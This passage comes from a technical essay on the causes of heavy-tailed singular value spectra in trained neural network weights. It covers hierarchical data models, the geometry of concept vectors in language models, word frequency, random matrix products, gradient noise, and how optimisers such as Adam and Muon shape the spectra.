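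Each example starts as a class label. A randomly chosen rule replaces the label with a pair of high-level symbols, further rules replace each of these with a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m interchangeable expansions, called synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and has to predict the label.

With 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, 8 synonyms and 3 levels, each input has 8 symbols and there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need roughly

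$$P^*=n_c\,m^L$$

training examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Networks with only two layers needed a number that grew in proportion to all the possible inputs.

They then tested whether the deep networks had learned the hierarchy. They replaced all the pairs at level l of an input with synonyms and measured how much layer k's activations changed:

$$S_{k,l}=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(x')\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(y)\rVert^2} .$$

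In this formula, $x'$ is $x$ with the synonyms exchanged and $y$ is an unrelated input. A score of zero means the layer doesn't distinguish between the synonyms. In trained convolutional networks, the scores for level-1 synonyms dropped from layer 2 onwards, those for level-2 synonyms from layer 3, and so on. These scores are much stronger evidence of learned stages than a spectrum could be, because they measure which inputs each layer treats as equivalent.

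A hierarchy in the data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but changed the rules so that low-level symbols no longer correlated with the labels. Without these simple correlations to start from, the networks' accuracy stayed close to chance, in some cases even with over 90% of the possible inputs as training data.

The model also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. In a simplified version, a two-layer network takes one pair of symbols as input and is trained for a single step. With 8 symbols there are 64 possible pairs, and the first weight matrix has one column for each. With enough data, the columns for synonyms become identical, leaving at most 8 distinct columns, so the rank of the matrix is at most 8. When the network has learned this level of the hierarchy perfectly, the matrix therefore has at most 8 nonzero singular values,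 and its spectrum drops suddenly to zero instead of following a power law.

It's unclear how far these results apply to language. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that uses the same model, calls for versions closer to natural data, in which a network would have to use context to resolve ambiguity. It also proposes looking for hierarchies in real data by partly covering an example with noise, removing the noise with a diffusion model, and seeing what changes. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing language models by exchanging synonyms. Applying their measure to the outputs of successive MLP layers could show where a model starts to treat different wordings alike.

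### Do concept vectors form a hierarchy?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested for a tree of features in the unembedding vectors. They define a concept by its set of tokens, so "mammal" comes under "animal" if every mammal token is also an animal token. An animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing the balance between mammals and birds. From this requirement they derive

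$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0 .$$

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and reported that the vectors fit this geometry. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, that is, transformed them to vary equally in all directions.

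In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this geometry would appear almost anywhere. They got similar plots for categories made of unrelated words and for animal categories in an untrained model with random unembedding vectors. One of their explanations is that whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular, and perpendicular vectors satisfy the equation for any made-up hierarchy.

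To see why, let a, b and c be perpendicular token vectors of length one. Call the three tokens "bleggs" and call the first one a "lant". If we represent each category by the average of its tokens, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Their dot product is 1/3, and the blegg vector's dot product with itself is also 1/3, so

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}})=0 .$$

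The categories mean nothing, but the result is exactly what Park and colleagues look for. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the tokens in their version of this example, which gives −2 instead of zero. The argument works with averages, which match the scaling that Park and colleagues use.)

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as the critics also point out, but that alone can't explain the result. If the mammal and animal vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the animal vector and the difference (mammal minus animal) would be −0.71. The cosine is zero in the made-up example only because the smaller category's token is also one of the larger category's tokens.

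A member of Park's team made a similar point in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post with some of the same criticisms. New control experiments had shown that shuffled unembedding vectors also satisfy the equation as long as the larger category includes the smaller one's tokens. The team then estimated the two categories' vectors from separate sets of tokens, and only the real vectors still satisfied the equation.

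The split-token test is much better than the original one, because if the vector for mammals still contains the vector for animals when the two come from different words, the model must represent those words as having something in common. The result suggests that some of the geometry is real, although the critics were right that the original plots showed very little.

Cosines near zero still don't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart applied the same measure to vectors calculated from their co-occurrence curve, without any language model, and also got cosines near zero. Their version is less strict because they estimated each concept from a random 70% of its tokens, so most of the smaller category's tokens were also in the larger category's sample. Their control paired concepts with the wrong parents, which would give cosines well below zero even for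 unrelated vectors.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method handles only concepts that are single tokens, so it can't test whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player. The paper proposes a linear method for studying such hierarchies in intermediate layers. Activations in those layers are closer to the MLP computation, but they also depend on attention and on earlier blocks. To find a hierarchy in the MLP weights themselves, researchers could estimate what $W_{out}$ writes for specific and general concepts from separate sets of words, and check whether the specific outputs contain the general ones more often than with shuffled labels.

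## Causes of heavy-tailed spectra other than hierarchy

Even without a tree of categories, a trained matrix can get a heavy-tailed spectrum from how often words occur, how the network's layers are connected, or how the training algorithm updates the weights. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can tell them apart, but researchers have run only some of those experiments.

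### Word frequency

Word frequencies alone can produce a power-law spectrum. Under Zipf's law, the r-th most common word in a large body of text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r. If each token is represented as a vector x with a 1 in that token's own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the average of $xx^T$ is a diagonal matrix whose eigenvalues are the token frequencies, so they also fall roughly as 1/r. Shuffling the tokens in the text would destroy every relationship between words but leave these eigenvalues unchanged.

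Conjecture computed a similar matrix for real text, using the covariance between every pair of tokens in the vocabulary across 100,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the test set of the Pile. The matrix has about 50,000 rows and columns, and its spectrum was an "exceptionally clear power law" with a sharp drop at the end. Conjecture suggested that the weights and activations of language models mimic the spectrum of their training data, and that this might be the best way to predict text.

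The measurement shows that text has a power-law covariance, but not why. Suppose that each sequence consisted of N tokens drawn independently with frequencies $p_i$. The covariance of the token counts would be

$$N\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^T\big),$$

and its eigenvalues would be almost equal to $Np_i$. Meaningless text with realistic word frequencies would therefore give a power law too. Repeating the measurement on shuffled text would show how much the relationships between words add.

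Conjecture also remarked that the data covariance follows a different power law from the weights. This isn't a serious problem for their suggestion, because we wouldn't expect the exponents to match. As Irie and colleagues describe, gradient descent adds an outer product $\delta_t x_t^T$ to a weight matrix for each training input. If the error signals $\delta_t$ were random and independent of the inputs, the total change ΔW would satisfy, on average,

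$$\Delta W^T\Delta W\;\propto\;\sum_t x_tx_t^T .$$

The singular values of ΔW would then fall as the square roots of the eigenvalues on the right-hand side. If those eigenvalues fall as 1/r, the singular values fall as $r^{-1/2}$, which gives a rank exponent β of 1/2 and a tail exponent α of 2. Real error signals depend on the inputs and shrink as the model learns, so this is only a rough guide to the exponent.

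If word frequency causes the heavy tail, changing how often each fact or phrase occurs in training, with everything else held fixed, should change β. Making them all equally common should flatten the spectrum.

### Power laws in data and scaling laws

Conjecture linked their result to Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, who looked at two data sets: small colour images, and Wikipedia text embedded with GPT-2. From about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, both covariance spectra followed an approximate power law,

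$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-(1+a)},\qquad a>0,$$

before dropping sharply. Images contain no words, so word frequency can't be the only source of power laws in data. The text result is harder to interpret, because the embedding came from a trained model and may partly reflect its training.

Maloney and colleagues used these spectra to explain scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size or of the amount of training data. In their model, a network with N features captures about N directions in the data. The variance left in the remaining directions is approximately

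$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+a)}\approx \frac{N^{-a}}{a},$$

so the loss also falls as a power of N. With a = 0.5, four times as many features would halve it. The improvement stops when the amount of data becomes the limit.

The features in this model come from an untrained random layer. When Maloney and colleagues passed images through a random linear layer, widening the layer added only zero eigenvalues, but with a ReLU after it, widening the layer extended the power law. They summed this up as "power-law in, power-law out", though they found that the exponent fell slightly. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) shows mathematically that the exponent stays exactly the same in an idealised version of the model.

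Real transformers also have activations with power-law spectra. Conjecture found them in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that the decay gets gradually steeper in later layers. But power-law activations don't imply power-law weights. In the random-layer experiments, the activations had power-law spectra while the weights followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. Training has to transfer the pattern from the data to the weights, which these studies don't measure.

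Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) argue in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that the data alone can't determine the spectrum, because different architectures trained on the same data don't have similar exponents. The argument is good but less decisive than it looks, because matrix shape changes the fitted exponent even without training.

### Sums and products of random matrices

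Conjecture's *Addendum* explores an explanation based on architecture alone. If two residual blocks multiply their inputs by matrices A and B, the output is

$$(I+B)(I+A)x = x+Ax+Bx+BAx .$$

In a network with two residual blocks, the signal can pass through either block, both or neither. In a deep network, most of these paths involve products of several matrices. Conjecture filled such a network with random Gaussian matrices, scaled to stop the signal from vanishing or exploding, and examined the distribution of its outputs. The distribution was Gaussian with one block and became less Gaussian as blocks were added. It most resembled that of the trained weights in the 800-million-parameter Pythia model, which has 16 blocks, when the random network had about 10 to 20 blocks.

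Multiplying matrices spreads out their singular values because it repeatedly stretches some directions and shrinks others. For a large square Gaussian matrix scaled to have an average squared singular value of 1, the largest squared singular value is about 4. It is about 6.75 for a product of two such matrices and about 9.5 for a product of three, while many other values move closer to zero. But the largest value is bounded for any fixed number of matrices, so these products have a wide spectrum without a true power-law tail.

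Conjecture compared the distributions by eye, so the match at 10 to 20 blocks is weak evidence. The simulation's output comes from a stack of matrices, while a trained weight matrix is a single matrix that starts out Gaussian. The explanation works only if training incorporates products of matrices into that single matrix, a step the simulation leaves out.

The researchers did test one prediction, that matrices near the end of the network should have spectra closer to those of Gaussian matrices because fewer layers separate them from the output. In Pythia, the matrices that write to the residual stream roughly followed this pattern, but those that read from it did not.

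The prediction may have failed because it counts only the later layers, not because the explanation is wrong. Each training update also depends on the earlier layers, since it combines an input that has passed through them with an error signal that has come back through the later ones. This omission also makes the success for the writing matrices less convincing, because it isn't clear that the explanation predicts that result.

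If architecture is the main cause, deeper networks should develop heavier tails than shallow ones, even when both are trained on data with no power law. Conjecture's comparison of models trained with and without duplicate documents doesn't test this, because the models share an architecture and their training data probably have very similar word frequencies.

### Gradient noise

Most training algorithms estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy. Take a single weight w that has to predict y from x with squared error. A step with learning rate η changes it to

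$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta x^2)\,w_t+\eta xy .$$

Because x is random, the noise multiplies the weight as well as adding to it. Suppose each step doubles the weight with probability 1/5 and halves it with probability 4/5, then adds a small random number. The weight usually shrinks, but an occasional run of doublings makes it very large. In the long run, the chance that it exceeds a large threshold falls by a factor of four each time the threshold doubles, so the weight's distribution has a power-law tail.

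This theory explains heavy-tailed weights, not heavy-tailed singular values. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) describes extending it to spectra as a challenging open problem. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that the individual entries of trained weight matrices are mostly not heavy-tailed. The theory also predicts that the heavy tail will remain after the matrix's entries are shuffled, and that smaller batches will make it heavier.

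Training on one example at a time can also produce outliers. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a two-layer network on random inputs that varied equally in all directions, with a correct output that depended on only one direction. They examined the part of the first layer's weights perpendicular to that direction, which can't contain anything useful about the target. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the largest squared singular value of this part reached about 63, compared with an upper edge of 4 for the initial random matrix.

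The outlier appears because one prediction error drives the updates of all the neurons. Suppose those updates share a pattern c across the neurons, and that $g_t$ is the irrelevant part of input t. If $\epsilon_t$ is the strength of each update, they add up to

$$\sum_t \epsilon_t\,c\,g_t^T=c\,\Big(\sum_t\epsilon_t g_t\Big)^T .$$

However random the inputs are, this is a single outer product, so all of it goes into one singular value.

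This makes outliers weaker evidence of useful information. The outlier depends on the training task, because the target affects the errors, but it lies in directions that don't help with the task. In simulations, Demir and Doğan got better predictions on new data when they prevented training in those directions.

### Large steps without noise

Heavy tails can develop without gradient noise. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, trained two-layer networks on the full data set at every step, which removes the noise. With large learning rates, the spectrum first developed a spike above the random bulk and later became heavy-tailed.

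The spike comes from the first few gradients. If the target depends mainly on one direction, the early gradient is close to a single outer product. Adding an outer product to a large random square matrix creates an outlier only if its size exceeds half the matrix's largest singular value. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix whose largest singular value is about 1.28, adding an outer product of size 0.5 leaves that value almost unchanged, while adding one of size 2 raises it to about 2.2. Training with a small learning rate can therefore change what a network does without visibly changing the spectrum of its weights.

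Later growth of the tail seems to depend on the optimiser. In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026), Liu ran 330 experiments on Gaussian inputs with a target that depended on one direction. The data therefore had no word frequencies, no tree and no power law in its covariance. With Adam, many of the networks still met Liu's criterion for a heavy tail. Among these, the number of steps needed was roughly

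$$\tau\propto\Delta^{-0.63}\,d^{\,0.77},$$

where Δ is the gap between the spike and the bulk after the first step, and d is the number of inputs. Doubling the gap shortened the wait by about 35%, and doubling d lengthened it by about 71%.

Plain gradient descent did not meet the criterion at any setting Liu tried, even when it produced a spike. Neither did sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar contrast. On the same task, ordinary stochastic gradient descent left one spike, while Adam produced a heavy tail and reduced the test error from 0.108 to 0.087. Kothapalli and colleagues did get heavy tails with gradient descent, so the choice of optimiser probably matters less at some learning rates than at others.

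Liu's criterion for a heavy tail was loose, allowing a Kolmogorov-Smirnov score of up to 0.35, which is usually considered a poor fit. The experiments are good evidence that Adam can spread out a spectrum without any contribution from the data, but they don't show that it produces power laws.

*A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026) assumes that, after the first spike, the strengths along the leading directions already fall as a power of their rank. Its theorem derives the exponent of the final spectrum from the exponent of that power law. This may describe how a power law carries over to the final spectrum under Adam, but it doesn't explain where the power law comes from.

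### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. On its own, this shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, so the spectrum keeps its shape. During training, it can change the shape, because gradient updates keep restoring the directions the model uses while the rest of the initial random matrix fades, so the learned part makes up more of the spectrum.

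Weight decay shrinks the initial matrix slowly. With a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and decay setting of 0.1, it multiplies the weights by 0.99997 at each step, so the initial matrix keeps 97% of its size after 1,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Pythia's MLP spectra had largely taken shape by step 1,000, so weight decay is unlikely to explain them.

Liu also tested AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the results agreed closely with those for Adam. But the decay was weak, so this is little evidence of what stronger decay would do over a long training run. A better test would vary only the decay setting and check whether the bulk shrinks at the predicted rate.

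### Muon and Adam on the same data

The clearest evidence about optimisers in transformers comes from Muon, a newer alternative to Adam. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of the accumulated gradient, $B=USV^T$, and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. The update is then proportional to $UV^T$, so it has the same size along every direction in the accumulated gradient. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation instead of computing the full decomposition.

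Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on the same web text with each optimiser. They measured how evenly the squared singular values were distributed. If $q_i$ is the i-th squared singular value divided by their sum, one of their measures is the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big).$$

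A matrix whose eight singular values are equal has an effective rank of 8. The matrix for the eight-item tree from the previous section, with squared singular values of 15, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has an effective rank of about 4.8.

Across ten random seeds, Muon gave $W_{out}$ and the attention value and output matrices much flatter spectra than Adam did. The difference appeared from the start of training, in both plain and gated models. Adam's spectra also varied more between seeds and during training. The data and architecture were the same, so the optimiser must have caused the difference.

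To find out where Muon helps, the researchers applied it to some matrices and Adam to the others. The table shows the validation loss after 10,000 steps (lower is better).

| Matrices trained with Muon | Plain MLP layers | Gated MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Attention query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Attention value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| One MLP input matrix | 3.717 | 3.785 or 3.792 |
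| $W_{out}$ | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| Attention value and output, and all MLP matrices | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

About 95% of the improvement remained when the query and key matrices were trained with Adam instead of Muon. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that Muon works best on the matrices that act as associative memories. Parameter count can't fully explain the results, because the value and output matrices are the same size as the query and key matrices.

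Another experiment tested recall of rare facts with synthetic biographies of over 200,000 people. The number of times each person appeared in the training data followed a power law, so some appeared far more often than others. Both optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people, but Muon did much better on the rare ones. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices helped much less than using it for the MLP, value and output matrices.

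A simple case shows how word frequency and the optimiser interact. Suppose that a linear memory stores K facts with perpendicular keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, and that fact i makes up a share $p_i$ of the training data. If the weights start at zero and K is large, the first gradient descent step is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i\,v_ik_i^T .$$

The singular values of this update are the frequencies of the facts. If the frequencies fall as 1/r, so do the singular values, even though the facts are unrelated, like those in the lookup table from the previous section. Muon sets these singular values to 1, which gives rare facts the same step size as common ones.

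Wang and colleagues proved that how often a fact appears in the data can affect how well a model learns it. In one of their examples, 20% of the facts make up 80% of the data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. If there are many facts, a model trained with one step of gradient descent large enough to learn the common ones still gives the correct answers to the rare ones a probability close to zero. A model trained with Muon learns both groups almost equally well. For a simplified version of Adam, the result depends on which coordinates the keys and values use.

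In these experiments, the Muon models had flatter spectra and lower loss, and they learned more of the rare facts in the biography test. These results count against using tail heaviness to measure how much a model has learned. They don't show that flat spectra cause better recall, since Muon might flatten spectra and improve recall independently.

### Separating the causes

Controlled experiments have isolated the effect of the optimiser and shown that small networks can develop heavy tails without gradient noise or structured data. Word frequency is a plausible cause with a clear mechanism, but none of these studies measures how the weights' spectra change when only word frequency is varied. The effects of architecture and weight decay are still conjectures.

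Several causes probably act together. In the linear memory, a heavy tail requires both unequal frequencies and an optimiser that preserves them. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a random-matrix model in which heavy tails come from longer training, correlations in the data and structure imposed by the architecture. The model predicts a power law with an exponential cut-off for trained weights. Thamm and colleagues found that this form fitted one VGG19 layer better than a pure power law.

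However, the model produces heavier tails by weakening the tendency of singular values to spread apart. This is hard to reconcile with Thamm and colleagues' finding that the gaps between singular values in trained image classifiers match those of ordinary random matrices. Because the model combines several influences, a good fit also wouldn't show which one caused the heavy tails.

Hierarchy and word frequency are especially hard to separate in natural text. Suppose one category covers all the items in a data set, two subcategories cover half each, four cover a quarter each, and so on. Ranked from most to least common, the categories have frequencies 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and so on. A balanced tree therefore roughly follows Zipf's law, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank. Individual words follow this pattern less closely, since "dog" is more common than "mammal", but features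 shared by many items still tend to occur more often than features shared by only a few.

Researchers could separate the effects of hierarchy and item frequency by adapting the matched-data experiment from the previous section. They would train models on a tree and on unrelated facts, each with equal and with unequal item frequencies. If unequal frequencies changed the spectrum in both cases, that would be evidence that frequency affects it. A difference between the tree and the unrelated facts at equal frequencies would be evidence for an effect of hierarchy.
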